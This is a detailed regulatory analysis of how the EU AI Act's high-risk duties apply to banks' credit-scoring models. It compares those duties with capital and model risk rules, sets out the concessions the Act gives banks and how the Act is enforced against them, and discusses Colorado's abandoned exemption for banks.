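The data on recent immigrants could produce such a conflict. The capital rules require banks to add a margin to their estimates where data are scarce. If the best estimate for a group is 4.5% and the margin is one percentage point, the bank sensibly uses 5.5% to calculate capital. But if it also used 5.5% for lending decisions, with a cutoff of 5%, it would reject the whole group. This conflict is manageable because the capital rules allow different estimates for the two purposes if the bank documents them and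 the difference is reasonable. It would be harder if the market surveillance authority found that one input was a stand-in for ethnicity. Removing that input from the scoring model could force a matching change to the capital model, which might need the banking supervisor's permission.

High-risk duties apply to an older system only after its design changes significantly. The draft would use the capital rules' definition of a material change to help decide whether a change is significant, so banks would not have to apply two unrelated tests to every update. But under the capital rules, whether a change is material depends partly on how much it lowers the bank's capital requirement, and a rebuilt model could refuse many more people from one group without changing that requirement much.

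### The dispute over simple models

The ECB also argued that the simplest credit models should not count as high-risk at all. Its example was regression, the method behind most traditional scorecards. Linear regression adds up weighted inputs to estimate a quantity. Logistic regression adapts this to probabilities. A very small version of a loan model might be

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −2.5 − 0.4 × income + 1.0 × debt payments + 0.8 × missed payments

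where *p* is the probability of default, income and debt payments are in thousands of euros a month, and missed payments are those in the past year. For an applicant who earns €2,500, pays €500 towards debts and has missed no payments, the right-hand side is −3.0, so *p* is about 4.7%. One missed payment raises the total to −2.2 and *p* to about 10%. The ratio *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), called the odds, rises by a factor of about 2.2 for anyone who misses a payment, whatever their income or debts. A bank can therefore read the effect of each input directly from the formula, without a separate explanation tool.

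The ECB bases its argument on this transparency. In its view, the AI Act's high-risk duties mainly address complex or self-learning systems whose workings are hard to see, and applying them to regression would add costs without reducing risk much. It also pointed out that banking supervisors already scrutinise regression models closely. Its guide to capital models already exempts regression from the stricter expectations for more complex methods.

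But a completely transparent formula can still be wrong. If the developers add 0.6 for anyone with less than two years of credit history in the country, the same applicant's total becomes −2.4 and the estimated default probability about 8.3%, so the bank refuses the loan. Everyone can see the 0.6, but not that it came from a handful of loans to recent immigrants, whose true default rate is 3%. Earnest's disputed model also began as a scorecard with weights that people had chosen. Transparency makes such faults easier to find once someone looks for them, which is a good reason to lighten the duties on explanation but a weaker reason to drop the duties on data and bias.

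The ECB's proposed wording raises further problems. It would have exempted credit-scoring systems that rely "solely on linear or logistic regressions under human supervision". Although existing supervision was part of the argument for the exemption, it was not limited to banks, so it would also have covered lenders and credit agencies that no banking supervisor examines. It also set no limit on the number of inputs. A regression with a thousand inputs, as some American car lenders' models had, is transparent only in a formal sense. The explanation beside the proposed text mentioned decision trees, but the text itself did not. This omission matters because a single small tree is easy to read, but the credit models that banks described to the ECB in 2025 mostly combine many trees.

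One argument for the proposed exemption is that it would give lenders a reason to choose simpler models, which are often only slightly less accurate. It would also reduce uncertainty about which systems the AI Act covers. The Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some uses of regression without clearly settling whether a credit scorecard is covered. DLA Piper reports that banks still struggle to work out which of their systems are AI systems and where each one ends. Hogan Lovells adds that this uncertainty leads firms to make conservative assumptions.

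Lawmakers did not adopt the exemption when they amended the Act in 2026, so fraud detection remains the only exception written into the credit-scoring entry. The Commission's draft does not mention regression in its discussion of credit scoring. It also takes the opposite position on human involvement, which it does not accept as enough on its own to take a system out of the high-risk category. A bank with a logistic scorecard therefore has to decide for itself whether the scorecard is an AI system. If it is, and it scores individuals for loans, the bank should expect the high-risk duties to apply.

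### The European Banking Authority's comparison of duties

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority published a comparison of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with existing EU financial law. Its staff focused on credit scoring and looked for provisions in the banking, payments and digital security rules that matched the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and incident reporting.

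Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025), an article from a regulatory news service, reports on the European Banking Authority's comparisons of the AI Act with financial law. The authority rated each comparison as fully aligned (the duties were "substantively identical"), partially aligned or complementary, and left it unrated if financial law had nothing comparable. By Vixio's count, only one comparison was fully aligned and roughly a third were unrated. Overall, the authority concluded that there were no significant contradictions, although firms would still need to put effort into combining the rules.

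The two sets of rules were fully aligned in one comparison, on the right to an explanation. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but only where other EU law does not already provide one, so applicants for personal loans will mostly rely on the directive.

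The law firm Linklaters gives an account consistent with Vixio's count. It reports that the authority found the AI Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complementary to existing duties to manage risks, keep records and report major technology incidents. Complementary duties cover similar activities, but a bank that has met one has not necessarily met the other.

The two sets of rules do not contradict each other, so a bank can obey both at once, but obeying one does not necessarily get it most of the way to obeying the other. Hogan Lovells makes the same point about prudential rules. Four days after the authority published its results, the European Parliament passed a resolution describing existing financial law as "mainly sufficient" for AI as firms currently use it. The comparison gives this view only limited support for credit scoring, because about a third of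 the results had no counterpart in financial law. Counting results is also a poor way to judge importance, since one missing duty could matter more to applicants than several that partly match.

### The duties one by one

The table shows the main harm each regime addresses under seven headings. "Bank rules" here means the American guidance and the EU's conditions for capital models.

| Subject | Bank rules | EU AI Act |
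|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Financial loss to the bank | Damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Data | Wrong estimates for the loans a bank holds | Discrimination against the people a system scores |
| Documentation | Dependence on the few people who built the model | Decisions that nobody can trace or check |
| Human oversight | Flawed models that nobody inside the bank stops | Wrong decisions about individuals that nobody corrects |
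| Accuracy | Above all, underestimated losses | Errors in either direction, and tampering |
| Monitoring | A gradual decline in performance | Harm to people after launch |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No counterpart | Harm to groups of applicants |

The AI Act requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and repeat these steps throughout the system's life. Bank risk staff also do this, but they decide how much effort a model deserves by its importance to the bank. If the example bank wrongly refused 100 immigrants a year and would have earned €300 on each loan, it would lose €30,000, far too little to affect the model's importance ranking. The AI Act's core duties do not depend on the amount of money at stake, so they are the same for a lender that scores 200 people a year as for one that scores two million.

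Bank capital rules and the AI Act differ on whom the training data should represent. For capital models, the data must represent the bank's actual borrowers. The AI Act requires data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, including the groups on whom the lender will use it, which include all applicants. In the fairness test of the loan model, minority applicants made up 17% of all applicants but only 13% of those the bank approved. A dataset could therefore match the bank's borrowers and still contain too few of the people the model tends to refuse.

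The Act also requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this, whereas American lenders mostly have to rely on estimates. But the Act sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. An approval ratio of 0.75 would be a reason to investigate in the EU, as it once was in American examinations, but the Act does not specify what the bank must then achieve.

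A bank can reuse more work in documentation than in any other area. A validation file already describes a model's purpose, data, design, tests and limits, and the AI Act requires much the same in a provider's technical documentation. Banks write their files for validators and examiners, who keep them confidential, whereas the AI Act also requires a provider to write instructions for whoever uses the system and to enter the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The system must also record its operation automatically, so that somebody can later reconstruct how it handled a particular applicant. A validation file can show that a model works for borrowers overall without recording how it decided any individual application.

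The two regimes use similar words for human oversight but mean different activities. Under the model risk rules, effective challenge takes place before launch and at each review, and concerns whether the bank should use the model at all. The AI Act concerns the people who work with the system every day, who must understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and be able to override or stop it. Neither regime requires a person to review every refusal, though a bank of this size could afford it. Spending ten minutes on each of the 5,100 people the loan model rejected in the fairness test would take 850 hours, or about half of one employee's year.

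The AI Act has no equivalent of independent validation for credit scoring. The provider checks its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies, with no outside body involved. Providers need a quality management system, but the Act does not require reviewers who are independent of the developers and have the standing to block a launch. A bank that replaced its validation team with the Act's procedures would lose one of its main safeguards against overestimating its own models.

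Bank rules on accuracy are more exact than the AI Act's, but they are one-sided. A bank must raise a capital model's estimates when defaults stay above them, but it has no matching duty to lower estimates that are too high, because a cautious estimate does not threaten its solvency. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, without favouring either direction, and protection against faults and cyberattacks. It is still unclear what counts as appropriate. European standards bodies are meant to supply the technical detail, and a firm that follows their official standards is presumed to comply. But only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

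Both regimes require monitoring after launch, and a bank could use the same monthly reports on its applicants, errors and overrides for both. They differ in what the bank must report to the authorities. EU rules on digital security make banks report major technology incidents, such as a failure that shuts down payments. The AI Act makes providers report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the loan model ran smoothly for a year while unlawfully discriminating against one group, the bank would probably have nothing to report under the digital security rules, because no computer system had failed, but it could well have to report the discrimination under the AI Act.

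The fundamental rights impact assessment has no counterpart in bank model rules. Most private companies that use high-risk systems do not have to write one, but the Act requires one from firms that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the firm must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the firm will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The firm must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

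The impact assessment is the first document in either regime that focuses on refused applicants, but it need not contain any measurements. The example bank could name recent immigrants as an affected group and list the loan officers' reviews as a safeguard without estimating how many creditworthy immigrants its model rejects. Its validators have the skills to make that estimate, but neither the bank rules nor the impact assessment requires them to.

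## How the EU AI Act treats banks that already have model rules

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to banks, but lawmakers made some allowances for them. For some duties, compliance with banking law is enough. For others, a bank can use its existing procedures and files, and for the rest it has the same work as any other company. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left these allowances unchanged.

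The example bank built its loan model and also uses it, so the bank will have to meet the duties of both a provider and a deployer once the high-risk duties apply to the model.

### Quality management

Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. It lists 13 elements, including design control, testing, data management and a clear division of responsibilities. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that follows the EU's rules on its internal governance automatically meets ten of them. The other three are risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents, and the bank must set these up as the Act requires.

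This is the Act's most generous concession to banks, and it rests on fairly general governance rules about how a bank organises itself, such as who is responsible for which risks. The EU's detailed, binding conditions for validation apply only to models that determine capital. If the example bank uses its loan model only to approve and price loans, Article 17(4) treats the bank as having adequate testing and validation procedures because its general governance is sound, without any check that those procedures suit the loan model.

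The clause is also vague about banks that fall short of the banking rules. The ECB's review of how banks governed their credit models led to formal findings of non-compliance, including some on validation. Article 17(4) doesn't specify whether a bank with such a finding loses the whole concession, loses it only for the element concerned, or keeps all of it unless it misses the deadline for a fix. Losing it only for the element concerned seems the most sensible, because a bank with weak validation may still manage its data well.

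Banks also have to take account of the official European standards for the Act. The only one for high-risk systems published by October 2026 covers quality management, a duty from which banks are mostly exempt. A bank need not follow it exactly, but a supervisor could reasonably ask why its procedures differ.

A software company that sold an identical loan model would have to build all 13 elements, unless it was itself a regulated financial institution.

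### Monitoring by the bank as deployer

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. A financial institution meets this duty by complying with the governance rules that apply to it, so the example bank can keep using its monthly reports on applicants, errors and overrides.

The same paragraph also requires a deployer to stop using a system, and to inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately. The concession refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so the safer reading is that banks still have both duties.

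This could change how a bank reacts to a bad report. Under model risk practice, the example bank might keep using a flawed model under tighter limits while its developers fixed it. But if the model was unlawfully refusing immigrants, the Act would probably require the bank to stop using it.

### Procedures the bank can merge

Article 9 requires a provider to manage the risks a system poses to people, and Article 9(10) lets a company that already has risk management duties under other EU law do this within its existing procedures. The example bank could therefore add the Act's steps to its model risk process and have one committee review everything.

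The steps stay the same. The bank has to test the model against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand, and consider whether the model could harm vulnerable groups. Suppose it requires the average estimate for every group of at least 1,000 past borrowers to be within one percentage point of the group's actual default rate. For a group of that size with a default rate of about 3%, chance can produce a gap of about one point. The model's estimate for recent immigrants, 8% against a true rate of 3%, would clearly fail once the bank had gathered enough records from other lenders. But the bank could choose a threshold for all borrowers together, and the model would pass, as it did in the backtest. Article 9 leaves this choice to the provider, so how well the merged procedure works depends on whether someone at the bank insists on checking groups separately.

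Under Article 18(3), a bank keeps a model's technical documentation among the files it maintains under financial law, and must keep it for ten years after the model goes into use. The required contents are the same as for other providers and include the model's accuracy for specific groups of people and the measures the provider used to check for discriminatory effects. A validation file that reports only overall results would lack both, so the bank would need to run more tests before it could use one file for both financial law and the AI Act.

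The model must also log its operation automatically. Articles 19(2) and 26(6) let a bank store these logs with its other financial records. The Act requires the bank to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The example bank does not know whether a borrower has defaulted within a year until the year is over. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could no longer check how the model had reached an estimate that turned out to be wrong. This points to keeping the logs for well over a year, although data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep personal details.

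Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after launch. Article 72(4) lets banks build this into their existing monitoring, but only if the result gives an equivalent level of protection, a condition that the other merging clauses lack. The example bank's existing monitoring might well fail this condition, because data on early missed payments cover only people the bank accepted, whereas Article 72 covers continued compliance with all the high-risk requirements, including those on data and bias. The bank would probably have to add refusal rates by group and some evidence about how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

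The original law required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit scoring begin.

### Reporting serious incidents

A provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it has established that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The Act defines four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73(9), providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have to report only the breaches of fundamental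 rights law.

This barely reduces the bank's reporting work for the loan model, because a credit score is very unlikely to injure anyone or shut down a power station. The bank still has the one reporting duty that matters for its applicants.

That reporting duty will be awkward to meet. Suppose a monthly report on 1 March suggests that the model discriminates unlawfully against one group. The bank has until 16 March to notify the authority, but its lawyers may need months to decide whether the discrimination is unlawful. The Act allows an incomplete first report, which seems the best course here. The bank must also inform the authorities before it changes the model in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Developers who want to retrain a faulty model straight away should therefore first save a copy of the old version and check that the bank has notified the authority.

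### Duties without any concession

Banks get no special treatment on data, transparency, human oversight or accuracy, which are the requirements that most directly affect applicants.

Article 10 requires the bank to identify gaps in its training data and work out how to deal with them, so it cannot just note that it has few records of recent immigrants. It can fill the gap by, for example, adding credit bureau records to its own. The article puts particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, and the loan model is one of them. Immigrants it refuses leave no repayment record, so the next version will have even less evidence that the estimates were too high.

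The European Union already let providers of AI systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, since lawmakers reasoned that harmful bias can also result from how a company uses a system. A bank that buys its loan model can therefore use sensitive data about its own applicants to test the model for bias, if no other data would work.

The bank has to design the loan model so that loan officers can oversee it, and then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also has to state the model's accuracy in the instructions for use, which in this case it writes for its own staff. As a deployer, it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide on their loans.

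### How far earlier impact assessments count

The fundamental rights impact assessment is mostly new work for a bank, but Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an assessment it has already made for a similar case or on one the provider has made. If the example bank extended its personal loan model to car loans for the same kinds of customers, it could probably rely on the earlier assessment. Reusing that assessment for a model that scores shop owners would be harder to justify, because the people affected and the likely errors are different.

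The bank can also reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, but only where they meet one of the Act's obligations. Before the Omnibus, the Act required its own assessment to complement the data protection one, which suggested two separate documents. A typical data protection assessment would describe the applicants and the risks to them. It might not explain how often the bank uses the model or what the bank will do if those risks occur, in which case the bank would have to add that information.

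Article 27 does not mention validation reports, although they contain most of what the bank knows about the model's errors. The bank can still use them when it describes the risks to each group, and a good assessment would do so.

Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire to simplify the fundamental rights impact assessment, but sets no date for it. The bank has to send the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority and update its assessment when the facts change.

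The penalties for skipping the assessment that Article 27 requires are less certain than those for breaching most other duties. A company that breaches a provider's duties, or the deployer duties in Article 26, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry this fine, so each country decides how to punish a bank that breaches it. The Omnibus closed this gap only for companies that the AI Office supervises, which can now face a fine of this size for any breach of the Act.

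### The bank's assessment of its own model

For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, before it puts the system into use. Article 43 calls this procedure internal control, and it has three steps:

1. The bank verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. Banking law already settles most of this for a financial institution.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the model meets the requirements on risk management, data, logs, transparency, oversight and accuracy.
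3. It verifies that the way it developed the model, and its plan for monitoring it, match the documentation.

The bank then signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the result. It adds a digital CE marking, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU, and registers itself and the model in the EU database.

The second step is the most important, and the Act lets the provider choose who does it. The example bank could give the job to its validators, who already know how to check a model's documentation for flaws. A lender without validators could let the developers assess their own work. Both would produce the same declaration, and an outsider could not tell from the database who had done the assessment.

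Outside assessors check high-risk AI in some products, such as medical devices. Among the Act's listed uses, they check only some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The Commission can require outside checks for credit scoring too, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

A bank must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the example bank's first assessment explains that it will refit the formula every year on new loans, with the same inputs and fixed limits on accuracy, those refits should not require a new assessment. Adding an unplanned data source might require one, and using the model to score shop owners almost certainly would.

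The table shows the result for the example bank.

| Duty | Articles | Concession to banks | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Deemed compliance for 10 of 13 elements | Risk management, monitoring and incident reporting |
| Monitoring as deployer | 26(5) | Deemed compliance | Stopping use and notifying others if the model endangers people's rights |
| Risk management | 9 | Merged with existing procedures | Identifying and reducing risks to applicants |
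| Technical documentation | 11, 18 | Kept with financial records | All the usual contents, including accuracy by group |
| Logs | 12, 19, 26(6) | Kept with financial records | Recording the model's operation and keeping the logs for at least six months |
| Monitoring as provider | 72 | Merged, if protection is equivalent | Checking compliance with all the requirements |
| Incident reporting | 73 | Only breaches of fundamental rights law | Reporting these within 15 days |
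| Data, transparency, oversight and accuracy | 10, 13, 14, 15 | None | All of it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 | None specific to banks; some reuse of earlier assessments | The parts that earlier assessments do not cover |
| Conformity assessment, declaration and registration | 43, 47–49 | None specific to banks; self-assessment applies | All of it |

The concessions reduce paperwork more than they reduce testing. A well-run bank can avoid duplicate governance policies, archives and monitoring systems. It still has to check whether its data represent its applicants and how accurate the model is for each group, which its existing rules never required for a model of this kind.

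### What the 2026 amendments gave product makers

The Omnibus created two new ways for sector law to replace the Act's duties, but both are for products, which may be less than banks expected. The Act's two main categories of high-risk system are listed uses, such as credit scoring, and AI that is part of a product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, that falls under a listed EU safety law.

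The first new route is the equivalence power in Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit the Act's duties where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions in legal acts, and either the European Parliament or the Council of member states' governments can block each act within three months. The Commission compares the laws duty by duty, so medical device law might replace the Act's rules on accuracy while the rules on training data continued to apply.

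The power covers only the requirements for systems and the duties of companies that supply them, not the duties of deployers in Articles 26 and 27. A hospital that used a partly exempt medical device would therefore keep its duties as a deployer.

The second route applies to machinery. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the Act's product list has two parts. Makers of Section A products must satisfy both the Act and their own safety law. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to Section B products, but the EU takes them into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

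Manufacturers will still face similar rules. The Commission has to add provisions to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. These provisions must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for other products, so that there is no gap. In the Omnibus's preamble, the EU asks for a level of protection consistent with the Act's. Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those for the Act.

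The machinery model therefore takes a good deal of legislative work. If the EU treated banks the same way, it would have to add rules on representative data, bias and oversight for credit models to banking law, which now lacks most of them.

### Why the new routes exclude finance

Neither route covers financial services law because both depend on the product list, which does not include banking law. Lawmakers could have changed this. No published document explains why they did not, but the history of the negotiations suggests a reason.

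The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. A European Union research briefing from March 2026 lists the proposal's main changes, and neither the equivalence power nor the machinery move is among them. Manufacturers seem to have pushed for both. On 12 March 2026 several business organisations wrote to the Parliament and the Council, warning of overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. They wanted AI requirements for products to come through the safety laws that already governed those products.

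The product list was one of the hardest parts of the negotiations. Disagreement over it delayed a deal that had been expected in late April, according to *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Euronews' *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives, all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal at 4 am on 7 May, after last-minute proposals to exempt machinery.

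Financial institutions and their supervisors also raised concerns about overlap, but they asked for smaller changes. In 2025 the Parliament's economic committee adopted a report on AI in financial services. According to Linklaters' *Parliamentary committee warns of overlap between EU AI rules and financial regulation*, the committee feared that overlapping rules could slow the use of AI in finance, and thought financial law could deal with most of the risks. On 25 November 2025 the full Parliament asked the Commission and national authorities to resolve inconsistencies, partly through the Omnibus. The Commission had published its Omnibus proposal six days earlier.

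The European Central Bank welcomed the existing deemed compliance because it spares banks from reporting twice and from potentially conflicting views among supervisors. Its main requests were an exemption for simple regression models and a better legal basis for sharing information. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland asked for consultation if the banking sector could not meet an August 2027 deadline. It also asked for a definition of "financial institution", perhaps as a list of laws like the one for products.

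The most likely explanation is that the financial industry already had its own clauses and did not press for a new route as hard as manufacturers did. Just after the proposal appeared, the European Banking Authority had also found no significant contradictions between the Act and financial law, which made the overlap look less urgent. This is an inference from what each side published, and private lobbying may have differed.

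Lawmakers left the list Ireland wanted out of the articles on banks, which still refer in general terms to institutions with governance duties under EU financial law. An ordinary bank clearly qualifies. A lender that takes no deposits may qualify, depending on which EU laws apply to it, and a company that only calculates credit scores probably does not. The concessions are therefore least certain for the lenders with the least experience of model validation.

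The Commission could still take credit scoring out of the high-risk category. Article 7(3) lets it remove a use from the list if that use no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower overall protection under EU law. In judging the risk, the Commission must consider whether other EU laws effectively prevent the harm or provide redress. It must also review the list every year. But this power would be poorly suited to a problem specific to banks, because removing credit scoring from the list would exempt every lender from the high-risk rules for that use, including lenders that no banking supervisor examines.

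### Who enforces the Act against banks

Under Article 74(6), the national authority that supervises a bank under financial law is also the market surveillance authority for the bank's high-risk AI systems, but only those directly connected with financial services. The example bank's loan model qualifies. If the bank used AI to sort job applications, another high-risk use, a different authority would normally be responsible.

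Article 74(7) lets a country choose a different authority for banks if it ensures coordination. Italy's AI law of 2025 kept the default by giving the role to its central bank and its securities and insurance supervisors, and Ireland also named its central bank. Many countries were slow to set up any system. In early 2026 Ireland supported further discussion of a German suggestion to give governments more time, or to delay legal action against those that were late. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe's financial markets, complained that supervision was fragmented and urged governments to finish their arrangements and use existing financial authorities wherever possible.

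As the market surveillance authority under the Act, a financial supervisor can demand full access to the loan model's documentation and to the data the bank used to train and test the model. It can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted the other methods.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind AI chatbots). Under Article 75, this does not apply to systems that financial institutions provide if Article 74(6) covers them. The reason given in the preamble is that national authorities should remain responsible where a sector has its own supervision.

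Suppose the example bank buys a general assistant from an AI company that also made the underlying model. The AI Office supervises the AI company, while national authorities supervise the bank's use of the assistant, so a problem with the assistant could involve both. If the bank instead built a credit-scoring system on its own general-purpose model, the national financial supervisor would be responsible for the whole system, so the bank would not have to deal with the AI Office over its own credit models.

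### What the ECB can and cannot pass on

The European Central Bank (ECB) is not a market surveillance authority, and in its March 2026 opinion it said it understands that it does not need to apply the AI Act in its supervision. Its legal mandate covers the soundness of banks, while national authorities check conformity with the Act and punish breaches. More generally, the ECB warned that banking supervisors "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the Act.

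This creates a problem for deemed compliance. Suppose the ECB supervises the example bank, and ECB inspectors find that the bank's validators are not independent and have never tested the loan model. The bank may then be failing the governance rules that allow it to skip most of Article 17, but the national authority that enforces Article 17 might assume that the bank's governance is sound. The authority's staff may already know about the findings, because they usually work with the ECB in the teams that supervise large banks. But they may not be free to use what they learned there for a different purpose.

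Under Article 74(7), national authorities that both supervise euro-area banks and enforce the Act should promptly tell the ECB about anything relevant to its work. The ECB pointed out that the Act mainly treats it as a recipient of information. It asked for an explicit legal basis for itself and national banking supervisors to share supervisory information with market surveillance authorities when those authorities need it, under the usual professional secrecy rules. It also asked lawmakers to extend the reporting duty to market surveillance authorities that are not banking supervisors, which would matter in any country that gives enforcement to a separate agency.

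Lawmakers left Article 74(7) unchanged. They wrote in the preamble that the Commission and national authorities should avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement, but a preamble does not give anyone the power to hand over a confidential file. The national authority can still ask the bank directly for the model's documentation, so the main problem is that it may not know which bank to ask.

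Bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality and data protection authorities, have a clearer right to information. Article 77 lets them request any documentation a bank keeps under the Act if they need it for their work. Under the Omnibus, they now send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must provide the material or obtain it from the bank without undue delay. The rights bodies keep any other powers they have to approach companies directly.

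If immigrants complained to an equality body about the example bank, the body could therefore obtain the model's accuracy for each group and the bank's tests for discrimination. It is less clear whether the body could also see the validation report, which the bank writes mainly for banking purposes but may well keep in the same file as the technical documentation. This question is likely to arise for banks that merge their files, and some may respond by keeping the documents separate, which would defeat part of the purpose of merging them.

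### The missing guidelines on overlap

The Commission could settle many of these uncertainties through guidance. Article 96(1)(e) requires it to issue guidelines on consistent enforcement and on how the Act relates to product laws and to "other relevant Union law", which includes financial services law. The article sets no deadline, and there was no sign of the guidelines by early December 2026.

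The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish a second set of guidelines, on merging procedures, by 1 August 2027. They will explain how to use provisions such as Article 9(10), but only for companies that make products under the laws in Section A. Banks also rely on Article 9(10) and may find the reasoning useful, although the guidelines will not cover Article 17(4), the clause that matters most to them.

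The Commission's record on similar tasks is discouraging. It was due to issue its guidelines on high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but had published only a draft by early December. During the negotiations, Denmark proposed making guidance available at least six months before the rules apply. For credit scoring, that would mean guidance by 2 June 2027, three months before the Commission's deadline for its guidance on monitoring plans.

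The Commission could most usefully clarify how a supervisor's finding of weak governance affects a bank's deemed compliance, and what counts as equivalent protection in monitoring. Otherwise, national authorities will have to answer these questions separately, and a bank that lends in several countries could get different answers about the same model. The European Central Bank has asked the Commission to coordinate its guidance with the EU's financial supervisors.

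## US state laws that exempt supervised banks and insurers

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed the first comprehensive AI law in any US state, which would have completely exempted banks whose supervisors' rules were at least as strict as the state's. The EU AI Act has no such exemption. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado law on 17 May 2024, but legislators replaced it two years later, before it took effect, and the new version has no exemption for banks. The abandoned clause is still the clearest attempt to write a bank equivalence exemption. Large changes to federal rules in those two years exposed its main difficulty.

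### What the 2024 law would have required

The 2024 law covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about someone, or were a substantial factor in one. Lending decisions counted, so the law would have applied to the example bank's loan model whenever it scored someone in Colorado. Without the exemption, the bank would have had to:

- use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment *or impact*
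- run a risk management programme aimed at that discrimination
- write an impact assessment for the model, then a new one every year and within 90 days of a substantial change
- review the model every year to make sure it was not discriminating
- tell applicants about the model, and offer those it refused the main reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal
- describe its high-risk systems on its website
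- report any discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

Under the exemption, a bank or credit union was "in full compliance" with Colorado's requirements if a prudential regulator examined it under published guidance or regulations on the use of high-risk AI. The guidance or regulations had to impose requirements "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" Colorado's. They also had to require the bank to audit its high-risk AI regularly for compliance with anti-discrimination laws, and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination that the AI caused or could foreseeably cause.

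Insurers complied automatically if they were subject to Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms, with no need to compare the two laws. Mortgage lenders benefited from another exception that required no comparison. It covered systems developed or approved by a company under the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The bank exemption covered the whole institution. Read literally, it would also have exempted the software a bank used to screen job applicants, although model risk guidance was not written with hiring in mind.

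The law did not name anyone to decide in advance whether federal guidance was equivalent, so a bank would have judged this for itself. If the attorney general disagreed and sued, the bank would have had to prove that it qualified. Cooley called the exemption "murky". Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a bank that wrongly claimed the exemption and denied 1,000 rejected applicants their right to an appeal could in theory have faced $20 million in penalties. A court would probably have imposed far less, but a cautious bank might well have met the law's requirements anyway.

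### When the benchmark moves

The standards for banks changed while Colorado's law was not yet in force, and the state's legislators had no vote on any of the changes. By 30 June 2026, when the delayed law was due to start, the agencies had replaced the 2011 guidance, and the OCC had withdrawn its handbook and stopped looking for disparate impact. The CFPB's new rule on disparate impact followed three weeks later.

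If the law had started on time, the example bank had claimed the exemption, and the attorney general had sued, the bank would probably have first pointed out that the exemption accepted "guidance". The Federal Reserve had confirmed in its 2021 rule that guidance does not bind banks, so legislators who accepted guidance in 2024 presumably accepted something unenforceable. Requiring the bank to show that it was subject to binding rules would make the word "guidance" in the exemption pointless.

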